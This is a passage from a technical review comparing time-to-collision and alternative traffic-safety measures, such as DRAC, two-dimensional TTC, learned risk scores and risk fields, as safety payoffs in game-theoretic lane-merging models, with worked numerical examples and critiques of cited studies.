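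Adding headway accounts for the danger itself, which is why Vogel distinguishes it from time-to-collision. The tailgating pair has a headway of 0.27 seconds. Headway takes a single division to calculate, so it can be added to any payoff, but the result depends on how the modeller combines the two measures. Kang and Rakha average the two terms, which gives this pair 0.15, on the safe side of zero like the earlier 5-metre cut-in. Taking the lower term instead would give −0.70.

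Another repair is potential TTC, which assumes that the leader starts braking at a steady rate while the follower keeps its speed:

potential TTC = (√(closing speed² + 2 × braking rate × gap) − closing speed) ÷ braking rate

If the vehicle in front brakes at 6 m/s², the tailgating pair has a potential TTC of 1.6 seconds, slightly less than the 1.8 seconds above because the follower never brakes. The lag vehicle in the running example, 20 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s, has a potential TTC of 1.9 seconds, compared with an ordinary TTC of 4 seconds.

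*PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)*, an entry in the online catalogue Criticality Metrics, rates the measure as usable while driving but notes that it can raise the alarm too often. With a 3-second threshold and braking of 6 m/s², two cars at equal speeds count as dangerous whenever the gap is under 27 metres. Many drivers on busy motorways keep smaller gaps without incident.

The formula also goes wrong in slow traffic. If both cars travel at 5 m/s with an 8-metre gap, the leader stops after 0.8 seconds and the follower reaches it after 2.0 seconds. The formula again gives 1.6 seconds because it has the leader reversing towards the follower after stopping. A program needs an extra check for a stopped leader, but the calculation takes only a square root and a few multiplications, so it is fast enough to use in a payoff. Choosing how hard the imaginary leader should brake is more difficult.

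PICUD, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration, also assumes emergency braking, but by both vehicles. It is the distance that would remain between them if they braked equally hard to a stop, with the follower reacting late. With a one-second delay, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues' formula gives the tailgating pair a PICUD of −22 metres, or −2 metres with the same gap at 10 m/s. TTC is the same in both cases. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues object that an index that can be positive or negative is awkward with several neighbours, because a large gap ahead could cancel a dangerous one behind. A payoff can avoid this by penalising only negative values.

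### Nearly equal speeds

When two vehicles travel at almost the same speed, small measurement errors can determine whether TTC is defined. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) shows how errors in recorded positions affect calculated speeds. If each position has a random error with standard deviation σ, and speed is calculated from the positions one time step before and after, the speed has an error with standard deviation σ ÷ (√2 × time step).

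With an error of 10 centimetres and ten readings a second, each speed is off by about 0.7 m/s, and the difference between two vehicles' speeds by about 1 m/s. Suppose a car has cut in 5 metres ahead of another at exactly the same speed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the readings look like this:

| Measured closing speed | Share of readings | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero or less** | 50% | None |
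| **0 to 1 m/s** | 34% | Above 5 s |
| **1 to 2 m/s** | 14% | 2.5 to 5 s |
| **Above 2 m/s** | 2% | Below 2.5 s |

A five-second encounter has 50 readings, so on average about one shows a TTC below 2.5 seconds. The minimum TTC, the usual summary of an encounter, would then reflect mostly noise. St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno (2015), in *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis*, recommend the 15th percentile instead, which would be about 4.8 seconds in this example if readings without a TTC count as very long ones. The percentile is less sensitive to single bad readings, but it also misses a real danger that lasts only a moment.

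Errors of this size occur in the data used by several merging games. In the recordings from US Highway 101 and Interstate 80, Thiemann and colleagues found that speeds clustered around values about 0.7 m/s apart, and they suspect that data processing caused the clustering. *HERMES* cites a 2026 comparison in which post-encroachment time from automatic tracking was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values from accurate trajectories.

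In a payoff, inverse TTC is the simplest remedy because it passes smoothly through zero as the speeds become equal. Smoothing the speeds also helps. Thiemann and colleagues smoothed speeds with a width of one second, but their method uses readings from before and after each moment. A vehicle deciding in real time can average only past readings, so its estimate lags behind the traffic.

### Speeds that change

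In the running example, TTC is 4 seconds whether the lag driver is braking to let the subject vehicle in or accelerating to keep it out. *HERMES* notes that TTC can therefore give a false alarm when a driver is already taking evasive action. Modified TTC, which Ozbay and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that both vehicles keep their present accelerations instead of their speeds. It is the earliest positive time t at which

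gap = closing speed × t + ½ × relative acceleration × t²

where relative acceleration is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's. If the subject vehicle keeps its speed, the lag driver's acceleration changes the result as follows:

| Lag driver's acceleration | TTC | Modified TTC |
|---|---|---|
| **1 m/s²** | 4 s | 3.1 s |
| **0** | 4 s | 4 s |
| **−0.5 m/s²** | 4 s | 5.5 s |
| **−0.7 m/s²** | 4 s | No collision |

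Modified TTC separates yielding from blocking, but it is very sensitive to the measured acceleration. If the lag driver is braking at 0.6 m/s², modified TTC is 6.7 seconds. Underestimating the braking by 0.5 m/s² reduces it to 4.2 seconds, and overestimating it by the same amount gives no predicted collision.

Such errors are small compared with those in recorded traffic data. By Thiemann and colleagues' formula, the error in acceleration is √6 × σ ÷ (time step)², where σ is the position error. At ten readings a second, even a one-centimetre position error produces an acceleration error of 2.4 m/s², several times the braking that matters in the example. In an early set of recordings from Interstate 80, two-thirds of the accelerations were at least 3 m/s² in magnitude, compared with about 10% in the later recordings. One driver in the early set appeared to switch between hard braking and hard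 acceleration several times a second.

Thiemann and colleagues needed a smoothing width of 4 seconds to remove this noise from the accelerations. A lane change takes about as long, so the smoothing blurs the moment when a lag driver starts to yield. Behera and colleagues averaged ten successive readings, which caused a delay of about 0.25 seconds. They considered the delay harmless because the vehicles in their simulations accelerated steadily, but warned that real applications may need better filtering. In the tailgating example, where the cars touch after 1.8 seconds, the delay would take up about a seventh of that time. Modified TTC would also give no warning until the leader had started to brake.

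Assuming constant speed can also distort TTC data from road detectors. A detector measures each vehicle's speed as it passes, so it records the leader's speed before the follower arrives. If the leader brakes in between, the leader's recorded speed is too high and the calculated TTC is too long. Thiemann and colleagues placed virtual detectors in recorded traffic and found that such data greatly underestimate how often TTC reaches critical values.

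Modified TTC takes about as long to compute as potential TTC, so computation time isn't an obstacle to using it in a payoff. Its weak input is the measured acceleration, which a game can often replace with an assumed acceleration for each action, as in the earlier table of predicted values. If "yield" means braking at 1 m/s² and "block" means holding a steady speed, the predicted result of merging is no collision when the lag driver yields and a TTC of 4 seconds when the driver blocks. The measured acceleration is then useful mainly as evidence of which action the lag driver is taking.

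### Vehicles in different lanes

A lane change takes time, and the gap keeps shrinking while it happens. In the running example, if the subject vehicle needs 3 seconds to move into the lag vehicle's path, the lag vehicle is then 5 metres away and the TTC has fallen from 4 seconds to 1 second. A lag driver who notices the merge only then and takes a second to react can't avoid a crash.

The simplest fix is to subtract from the time-to-collision the time the subject vehicle needs to enter the lane, so that the payoff depends on how quickly the vehicle moves over. If it enters in 2 seconds instead of 3, the lag driver has 2 seconds left instead of 1.

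Ordinary TTC can also be too pessimistic, because the lag vehicle might pass before the subject vehicle has moved far enough to be hit. Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022), in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, developed a version of the two-dimensional TTC that covers both possibilities with two checks:

- **Rear-end collision:** Find when the follower's front bumper will be level with the leader's rear bumper. This counts as a collision only if the vehicles' widths overlap at that moment.
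- **Sideswipe:** Find when the sides of the two vehicles will meet. This counts as a collision only if their lengths overlap at that moment.

The two-dimensional TTC is the shorter of the times that pass their check. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and the subject vehicle is moving sideways at a steady 0.7 m/s. The lag vehicle is again closing at 5 m/s.

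| Lag vehicle's gap | Ordinary TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 m** | 4 s | 4 s | Rear-end collision |
| **6 m** | 1.2 s | 2.4 s | Sideswipe |
| **2 m** | 0.4 s | None | Lag vehicle passes first |

A program that applies the sideswipe check has to use the absolute distance between the fronts. Otherwise it would also count the third case as a sideswipe, although the lag vehicle's rear bumper is already a metre past the subject vehicle when the sides would meet.

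Guo and colleagues tested the measure on data from connected vehicles in ordinary traffic and found that the conflict risks it detected correlated highly with recorded crashes. This supports using the measure to find dangerous roads, but not necessarily to judge a single merge, since busy roads may have more conflict risks and more crashes.

A two-dimensional TTC shows no danger from the lag vehicle until the subject vehicle starts to turn. Suppose the subject vehicle takes 5 seconds to change lanes and its sideways speed rises smoothly from 0 to 1.4 m/s and back. With the lag vehicle 20 metres behind, the two-dimensional TTC has no value until about one second into the manoeuvre, when 3 seconds remain before collision. A payoff has to score the merge before it starts, so the planned path is a better input than the current motion. An automated subject vehicle already has a planned path, so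 using it takes little extra work.

Behera and colleagues adapted the measure to lorries with trailers, whose length makes sideswipes more likely to be mistaken for rear-end collisions. Their version also allows the vehicles to point in different directions. In CARLA, an open driving simulator, they simulated 15 cut-ins that ended in sideswipes and 15 that ended in rear-end collisions. Their version correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, against 7 for the older formula by Guo and colleagues, applied separately to the tractor and the trailer. The table shows the average error in the time to collision predicted 1.38 seconds before impact.

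| Measure | Sideswipes | Rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapted earlier formula** | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| **New measure, constant speed** | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| **New measure, constant acceleration** | 12.2% | 5.5% |

The new geometry greatly improved the sideswipe predictions, while adding acceleration made little difference. All three measures predicted a collision in every run, but every run ended in a collision, so we can't tell from this test how often they would raise false alarms. Behera and colleagues report a computing time of about 0.00001 seconds per prediction. At that speed, the planner with 2,500 pairs of paths would need about 25 milliseconds per decision, which fits within a tenth of a second.

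### Curved paths

If TTC is calculated with a constant direction on a curved ramp, each car's predicted path runs straight off the road. *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration* (Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal, so the car follows a circle. In one simulation, where two cars turned left from opposite sides of an intersection, the straight-line TTC predicted a collision throughout, while the curved version correctly predicted none.

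Nick Zinat Matin and colleagues also compared the measures on 21 recorded encounters in which at least one car turned and nobody crashed. Out of 1,819 calculations, the straight-line version gave 91 TTCs below 5 seconds and the curved version gave 68. They interpret the difference as fewer false alarms. Some of these readings probably were false alarms, but an encounter without a crash can still have been dangerous if a driver had to brake. Because the recordings contained no crashes, they also can't show whether the curved version misses any.

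A lane change is harder for this method to predict because the driver steers one way and then back. In the smooth 5-second lane change above, the sideways acceleration peaks at 0.88 m/s² after 1.25 seconds. If the steering stayed fixed from then on, the car would be 6.4 metres to the side of its original path three seconds later, almost two lanes over. The real car would be 3.4 metres over, so the straight-line prediction of 2.4 metres is closer.

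The version they tested also represents each vehicle as a circle 5 metres across. The circles of two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 metres apart would overlap, so ordinary overtaking on a motorway would count as a collision. They leave modelling the vehicles' actual shapes to future work.

Their algorithm computes each value in 2.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 39 for a simulation in steps of a hundredth of a second. The 24 values for the small game would take about 67 of the 100 milliseconds available, leaving little time for anything else. The planner with 2,500 pairs would need 7 seconds. Curved-path TTC is therefore more useful for checking one chosen manoeuvre on a ramp than for filling a payoff table.

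### The worst of many paths

All these measures predict one future for each vehicle. Worst TTC instead considers every path the vehicles could physically take and reports the earliest possible collision. Criticality Metrics' *Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)* recommends it for deciding which driving data to record or keep. Wagner, Knoll and colleagues explain that it appeals for safety testing because a measure should never rate a dangerous scene as safe, or the tester would overlook a fault in the automated vehicle.

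The table compares the measures in four scenes. Potential TTC assumes that the leader brakes at 6 m/s². Worst TTC assumes that each vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, a deliberately high limit.

| Scene | TTC | Potential TTC | Worst TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 m gap, both at 30 m/s** | None | 1.6 s | 1.0 s |
| **60 m gap, both at 30 m/s** | None | 4.5 s | 2.7 s |
| **20 m gap, closing at 5 m/s** | 4 s | 1.9 s | 1.3 s |
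| **Side by side in neighbouring lanes** | None | None | 0.5 s |

Two cars driving normally side by side have the worst score, because both drivers could swerve towards each other. The catalogue rates the measure as fast enough to compute while driving, so a payoff could include it, but that payoff would penalise overtaking more heavily than tailgating. The measure fits better as a first filter, because a program can skip the detailed checks for any neighbour whose worst-case TTC is long.

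### Studies that compare ways of predicting motion

Mohamed and Saunier (2013), in *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures*, object that most studies predict motion at constant velocity without justifying it. They compared four methods on video recordings of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts:

- **Constant velocity:** Each vehicle has one predicted path.
- **Small adjustments:** The program generates 100 paths per vehicle, with random changes in speed and direction at every step.
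- **Several starting points:** The program extends many points on each vehicle at constant velocity, which roughly represents its size.
- **Learned routes:** The program matches each vehicle to the paths that earlier vehicles took at that location.

The methods gave broadly similar TTC values but differed in how often they produced one. Constant velocity produced the fewest values, and the last two methods produced the most. Mohamed and Saunier treat a large number of measurements as a sign of robustness, which is only partly convincing because a method that predicts collisions too readily also produces more measurements.

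Their results for the two preferred methods show the trade-off:

| | Several starting points | Learned routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Collisions with a minimum TTC below 0.5 s** | 82% | 62% |
| **Conflicts with a minimum TTC below 0.5 s** | 37% | 12% |
| **Collisions with no TTC at all** | 2% | 7% |
| **Conflicts with no TTC at all** | 3% | 14% |

Calculating TTC from several starting points detected more of the collisions, but it also gave very short TTCs to three times as large a share of the conflicts. About 46% of the encounters to which it assigned a minimum TTC below 0.5 seconds were collisions, compared with 66% for learned routes. A payoff based on several starting points would therefore make the modeled drivers more cautious, while one based on learned routes would better separate crashes from near misses.

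To estimate how often evasive action would fail, Mohamed and Saunier also drew 100 random combinations of braking, acceleration and steering for each vehicle and calculated the share of pairs that still ended in a collision. This share reached at least 80% in 41% of the collisions but in only 3% of the conflicts. In 17% of the collisions, it never rose above 20%, so the drivers could probably have avoided the crash. Each value requires checking 10,000 pairs of paths, so a small game with 24 values would need 240,000 pairs per decision, too many for most vehicles to check ten times a second.

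St-Aubin and colleagues examined one of the largest sets of vehicle paths collected for this purpose at the time. They found that the results of constant-velocity prediction depended on context, particularly in car-following, and they also recommend learned routes. On a ramp, learned routes would include the end of the acceleration lane and the tendency of most drivers to use much of it before merging. These routes are quick to look up once someone has recorded enough traffic, but a new ramp has no recordings. The routes also reflect drivers merging among other people, and human drivers may respond differently to an automated car.

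Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, treat all these measures as versions of one calculation. The modeller chooses how each vehicle will move, predicts the space it will occupy, and finds when the two spaces first overlap. Ordinary TTC assumes straight-line motion, constant speed and vehicles that have only a length. Compared with a three-dimensional version, one-dimensional TTC was off by about 20% when TTC was below 1.5 seconds and by up to 300% when it was longer. These errors were measured against a more detailed model, not observed crashes, but the pattern is plausible because small errors in predicted motion have more time to grow when TTC is longer.

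Payoffs in merging games mostly involve longer TTCs, because drivers have to decide before a crash is imminent. The general method suits these payoffs because the modeller can replace constant speed with a rule for how the lag driver responds, such as a car-following formula. When the motion model is linear, or a linear approximation is good enough, the program can calculate the predicted positions directly instead of simulating every step. It still has to search for the first overlap, so the amount of computation depends on how detailed the modelled vehicle shapes and movements are.

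## From time-to-collision to the chance and harm of a crash

Even a perfectly calculated time-to-collision (TTC) is only a time. To use it as a safety payoff, a modeller has to accept an argument with four premises:

1. A shorter TTC leaves less time to act.
2. Less time to act makes a crash likelier.
3. The relation between TTC and crashes is stable enough across situations for one threshold or formula to serve.
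4. The likelihood of a crash is what a safety payoff should contain.

The first two premises are hard to dispute when merges differ only in the size of the gap, but merges also differ in closing speed, in what the drivers are already doing and in how bad a crash would be.

### Equal times, unequal braking

Suppose the subject vehicle keeps its speed and the lag driver brakes steadily. The closing speed falls to zero at a constant rate, so on average it is half its starting value. The gap therefore shrinks by the closing speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The cars just avoid contact if this distance equals the gap, which gives

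needed deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC)

The two forms are equal because the gap is the closing speed multiplied by TTC. Researchers call this quantity the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC).

| TTC | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s | Closing at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 s** | 1.7 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| **3 s** | 0.8 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
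| **6 s** | 0.4 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |

At a TTC of 3 seconds, a lag driver closing at 5 m/s needs to brake only gently. A lag driver closing at 20 m/s must brake harder than 3 m/s², the most that UN Regulation 157 allows an automated lane change to require. The car in the earlier example, which ran out of acceleration lane and merged at 10 m/s, put the lag driver in that position. A TTC of 1.5 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s requires the same braking as a TTC of 6 seconds at 20 m/s, but a 2-second threshold would flag only the first.

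The time left to act also depends on the closing speed, because the driver has to start braking before TTC runs out. With braking of 6 m/s², the driver must start by the time TTC in seconds equals the closing speed in m/s divided by 12. A driver closing at 20 m/s with a TTC of 3 seconds therefore has 1.3 seconds to react, while one closing at 5 m/s has 1.6 seconds despite a shorter TTC of 2 seconds. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the first driver has 0.5 seconds and the second has 1.4.

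UN Regulation 157 already applies this reasoning to cut-ins. Its TTC limit is 0.35 seconds plus the closing speed in m/s divided by 12, which is the TTC at which a vehicle can just avoid contact by braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

DRAC doesn't solve every problem with TTC. When a car cuts in 5 metres ahead at the same speed as the car behind, the required deceleration is zero because the gap isn't closing.

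### Short times that need little action

A short TTC can also occur while a driver is successfully avoiding a crash. Suppose the lag driver in the running example brakes at 0.7 m/s² as soon as the subject vehicle merges, slightly more than the 0.63 m/s² needed to avoid a collision. TTC still falls from 4 seconds to 2.5 over the next 4.7 seconds before it rises again, although the braking needed has dropped to 0.35 m/s² by then. A payoff based on TTC would therefore indicate rising danger while the driver was avoiding the crash. The gap does shrink to about 2 metres, which is far too close at 25 m/s, but neither TTC nor DRAC would reflect that danger once the speeds matched.

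Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, describe a recorded merge at an intersection in which one car braked to let the other in. They measure danger by evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. It rose to 1.2 m/s² and then fell as the car braked. By the time it had dropped to 0.07 m/s², two-dimensional TTC had reached its lowest value, 1.64 seconds. Once the predicted paths no longer met, TTC jumped to infinity.

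Evasive acceleration can understate the danger. In the running example, it is only about 0.22 m/s² if the subject vehicle is already in the lag vehicle's path, because moving 1.8 metres sideways within 4 seconds takes less acceleration than matching speeds. The calculation treats swerving and braking as equally easy and ignores lane markings and other vehicles, so the manoeuvre that needs the least acceleration could lead into an occupied lane.

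### Scores on recorded crashes

Cheng and colleagues compared these measures on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 potential conflicts that did not end in a crash. They set each measure's warning threshold so that a fixed share of the harmless encounters would trigger it, then replayed the crashes to see how long before impact the warning came on and stayed on. The table also shows how much each measure reduced uncertainty about whether an encounter would end in a crash, averaged over the last three seconds.

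| Measure | Median warning, 10% false alarms | Median warning, 1% false alarms | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TTC** | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 20.8% |
| **DRAC** | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 20.5% |
| **Two-dimensional TTC** | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 40.1% |
| **Two-dimensional DRAC** | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 38.2% |
| **Evasive acceleration** | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 53.5% |

Short TTCs were associated with crashes, but ordinary TTC removed only a fifth of the uncertainty, and a warning 0.4 seconds before impact is too late for a human driver. Converting TTC into a deceleration barely changed the results, while adding the sideways dimension roughly doubled the information. The data include pedestrians and crossing traffic, where a measure designed for one lane is bound to do badly, so ordinary TTC would probably do better if tested only on vehicles in the same lane. The crashes also came from a different database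 than the harmless encounters, and differences in how the two were recorded could have affected the scores.

### From conflicts to crash frequency

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate crash frequency from TTC without crash records. It uses the rarest values in a dataset to estimate how often even rarer ones should occur. An analyst takes the minimum TTC of each encounter, keeps those below a threshold, and fits a curve to how far below it they fall. Extending the curve to a TTC of zero gives the chance that such an encounter becomes a crash:

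chance = (1 + shape × threshold ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape)

The scale describes how widely the short TTCs spread below the threshold, and the shape describes how quickly TTCs become rarer as they get shorter. In this invented example, a ramp has 10,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the scale is 0.25 seconds.

| Shape | Share of these encounters below 0.75 s | Chance of a crash per encounter | Crashes per year |
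|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.05** | 3.9% | 1 in 1,250 | 8 |
| **−0.10** | 2.8% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 |
| **−0.15** | 1.9% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.002 |

The share of very short TTCs halves from the first row to the last, but the predicted number of crashes falls by a factor of more than 3,000. Two ramps with similar TTCs could therefore have very different crash rates, and an analyst would need a lot of data to tell them apart.

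The estimate also depends on how the drivers get into conflicts. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the morning peak at five signalised intersections in Leeds with two kinds of drivers, one following a standard set of rules and the other a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic from 19 countries. They applied two-dimensional TTC and extreme value theory to both and compared the predictions with three years of police records.

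The learned drivers' conflicts gave crash rates close to the recorded ones, whereas the rule-based drivers' conflicts gave no meaningful predictions. Liu and colleagues had not calibrated the rules to the intersections, and they suspect this is why the rules failed. Their explanation fits the Shanghai study, in which estimates became accurate only after calibration. The drivers in merging games also follow formulas, so their short TTCs may lead to crashes at a different rate than real drivers' short TTCs do.

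The agreement with the police records is encouraging, but it is a weak test. If an intersection had three crashes in three years, the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate would run from 0.2 to 2.9, so a wide range of predictions would fit. The learned drivers' simulated crashes also predicted the real crash rate poorly, although their simulated conflicts predicted it well.

### A measure learned from normal driving

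A single TTC threshold does not account for circumstances, but the drone recordings of drivers' discomfort showed that the critical time differs between roads. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a comparison between the current spacing and the spacing drivers normally keep in the same situation.

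A neural network learns from ordinary traffic, without any crashes or danger labels. Given the relative speed, the direction of the other road user and other conditions, it predicts the distribution of spacings. The measure then asks for the number of encounters in that situation at which there would be an even chance that none was closer than this one. The score is the base-10 logarithm of that number:

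score = log₁₀[ln 0.5 ÷ ln(share of encounters with a larger spacing)]

A typical spacing scores 0. If only one encounter in a thousand has a smaller spacing, the number is 693 and the score is 2.84. The score doesn't require a closing speed, so the 5-metre cut-in at 30 m/s would score high if few drivers follow that closely.

The test data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded everyday driving. Jiao and colleagues used 2,591 dangerous events (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes) and 3,777 safe periods. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of dangerous events detected) over all thresholds. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.41 on these data. The warning times are the median times before impact or closest approach, at each measure's most accurate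 threshold.

| Measure | Area under the curve | Precision at 90% recall | Median warning | Warnings at least 1.5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned measure** | 0.900 | 81% | 2.60 s | 82% |
| **Emergency index** | 0.842 | 54% | 2.26 s | 75% |
| **Anticipated collision time** | 0.824 | 80% | 2.78 s | 77% |
| **Two-dimensional TTC** | 0.818 | 67% | 2.83 s | 86% |
| **Time advantage** | 0.700 | 64% | 1.73 s | 61% |

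The emergency index measures how strong an evasive action would have to be. Anticipated collision time is the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. Time advantage is a predicted post-encroachment time. Two-dimensional TTC gave the earliest warnings, but at the threshold that detected 90% of the dangerous events, a third of its alarms were false, compared with a fifth of the learned measure's.

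The results differ by type of event. This comparison uses a version of the learned measure that also accounts for weather, road surface, light and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement. The table gives the area under the curve.

| Measure | Rear-end (1,787 events) | Adjacent lane (611 events) | Merging (29 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned measure** | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.865 |
| **Emergency index** | 0.911 | 0.636 | 0.777 |
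| **Anticipated collision time** | 0.869 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| **Two-dimensional TTC** | 0.869 | 0.698 | 0.786 |
| **Time advantage** | 0.726 | 0.588 | 0.678 |

For rear-end events, TTC does about as well as the learned measure. The learned measure does better in merging, with a median warning of 5.1 seconds against 3.8 for TTC. Two-dimensional TTC detected fewer than 80% of the merging events at every threshold, probably because it is undefined while two vehicles travel on parallel paths. But there are only 29 events, so each one changes the detection rate by more than three percentage points, and the confidence intervals for the two warning times overlap.

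The researchers' choice of test events may also favour the learned measure. The recordings don't identify which road user posed the danger, so the researchers decided it by a vote across the competing measures, which included at least eight versions of the learned measure and four older ones. They excluded 2,284 of the original 4,875 events because the vote gave no clear result. Near-crashes make up 96% of the remaining events, so the test mainly shows which measures detect near-crashes.

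Jiao and colleagues propose using the score as a safety cost in motion planning, which would make it suitable for a payoff. But the score measures how unusual a spacing is among human drivers, so if most drivers on a busy motorway tailgate, tailgating there scores as normal. It might also penalise an automated vehicle for keeping a spacing that is rare among people but safe for a vehicle with quick reactions.

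### The harm that time-to-collision leaves out

The measures of Cheng and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues indicate the likelihood of a crash better than TTC does, but neither includes its severity. If nobody reacts, a merge with a TTC of 3 seconds and a closing speed of 20 m/s leads to a collision with 16 times the energy of one with the same TTC and a closing speed of 5 m/s. Severity also depends on mass. If two equal cars collide at a closing speed of 5 m/s and stay together, each changes speed by 2.5 m/s. A 1.5-tonne car hit by a 40-tonne lorry at the same closing speed changes speed by 4.8 m/s.

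Accounting for the harm of a crash can reverse a choice based only on its likelihood. Suppose one merge carries a 1% chance of a moderate injury and another a 0.1% chance of a death. On a scale where a death counts as 1 and a moderate injury as 0.047, the first merge has an expected harm of 0.00047 and the second 0.001. The second merge has about twice the expected harm, even though it is a tenth as likely to end in a crash.

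That scale comes from Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, who put harm into the payoff of a lane-changing game. Their safety cost multiplies four terms:

safety cost = proximity × severity × injury factor × value of a statistical life

- **Proximity** is exp(−TTC² ÷ 2R²), where R is a time constant fitted to recorded traffic.
- **Severity** rises with the energy of the crash, which depends on the closing speed and the vehicles' masses.
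- **The injury factor** runs from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.266 for a severe one and 1 for a death.
- **The value of a statistical life** is the amount people are willing to pay, between them, to prevent one death. A US government recommendation that they cite is $11.8 million.

Ji and colleagues estimated R at 1.98 seconds for US Highway 101 and 1.70 seconds for Interstate 80, and they interpret these values as drivers' average response times. With the first value, the proximity term is 0.88 at a TTC of 1 second, 0.32 at 3 seconds and 0.13 at 4 seconds. These numbers can't be crash probabilities, because about one in eight merges like the running example, with its TTC of 4 seconds, would then end in a crash. In Ji and Levinson's earlier model, a TTC of 4 seconds gave 0.0008.

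Taken literally, the formula also gives far too high a cost. With a severity of 0.5, a minor injury and a value of $10 million per life, the running example's merge would cost about $1,950. The product can rank lane changes by danger, but it doesn't give a credible dollar cost for them.

The subject driver incurs this cost for both the lag vehicle and the target-lane leader when changing lanes, and incurs none when staying. Once the subject vehicle has changed lanes, the lag driver's safety cost is the same for yielding and blocking, as in Kang and Rakha's game. In the model, harm therefore affects whether the subject driver merges but gives the lag driver no extra reason to brake.

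Ji and colleagues fitted the model to discretionary lane changes on the two highways and tested it on the remaining 30% of the data. On US Highway 101, it predicted the subject driver's action correctly in 4,428 of 5,050 cases. Always predicting that the driver stays in the lane would have been correct just as often but would have missed the 490 lane changes that the model detected. The reported 87% accuracy for both drivers together can't be right, because the counts for the lag driver alone give 84%.

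These results don't show whether the harm terms help, because the researchers didn't compare the model with a version that leaves them out. The data also had little variation in harm for those terms to explain, since the researchers excluded lorries and motorcycles, for which differences in mass matter most, and closing speeds are usually low in congested traffic. They then simulated tolls for lane changers, with payments to drivers who yield, and found more than 80% fewer conflicts in heavy traffic. They counted conflicts using a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds and a post-encroachment time threshold of 5 seconds, which don't distinguish minor conflicts from deadly ones.

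### Risk fields

A risk field assigns a level of danger to each point on the road around a vehicle. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues examined the driving safety field that Wang, Wu and Li proposed in 2015. This field is stronger around heavy vehicles and risk-taking drivers, weakens with distance and extends further in the direction of travel. The force it exerts on a nearby vehicle also depends on that vehicle's mass and driver, and on the road surface.

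Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues expected six factors to affect danger, and inverse TTC includes only two of them, closing speed and spacing. PICUD, the measure based on emergency braking by both vehicles, adds the vehicle's own speed and the driver's reaction time. The field also includes mass and road friction. It can therefore reflect both the chance of a crash and its harm, but it combines them into one number, so a modeller can't tell whether a high value means a likely minor crash or an unlikely severe one.

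The field adds the forces from surrounding vehicles as vectors, which is a problem for lane changes. Equal forces from the leader ahead and the lag vehicle behind cancel out, however strong they are. The trapped driver in the earlier example, with a TTC of 4 seconds on each side, could have a total force of zero. Adding only the sizes of the forces avoids this. The field also needs several calibration constants and a risk factor for each driver, which an automated vehicle can't observe directly.

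Xia, Chen and Su (2024), in *Risk Field Enhanced Game Theoretic Model for Interpretable and Consistent Lane-Changing Decision*, use a simpler risk field as the safety part of a two-player game. The field divides the target lane into regions by time headway and gives each region its own weight. They fitted the model to discretionary lane changes from Interstate 80, and report more accurate predictions than earlier models and steadier decisions around the moment the vehicle crosses the lane marking. The regions are easy to interpret, but if the weights depend only on headway, a lag vehicle closing at 10 m/s gets the same weight as one at the same headway that matches the subject vehicle's speed.

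### The case for keeping time-to-collision

TTC is easy to check because, if an automated vehicle merges when it shouldn't, an engineer can trace the decision to a gap, a closing speed and a threshold. The learned measure is harder to check, since even its simplest versions have about 773,000 parameters. Jiao and colleagues can rank the factors that contributed most to a score, but the ranking doesn't show whether a higher value of a factor raised or lowered the danger.

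TTC is also quick to compute. Jiao and colleagues report about 0.6 microseconds per value for two-dimensional TTC and 11 to 24 microseconds for the learned measure. A planner that compares 2,500 pairs of paths would need under 2 milliseconds for TTC and 27 to 59 milliseconds for the learned measure, both within a tenth of a second. Evasive acceleration takes about 5 milliseconds per value, so the same planner would need more than 12 seconds. Computing time therefore rules out evasive acceleration for large payoff tables, but not the learned measure.

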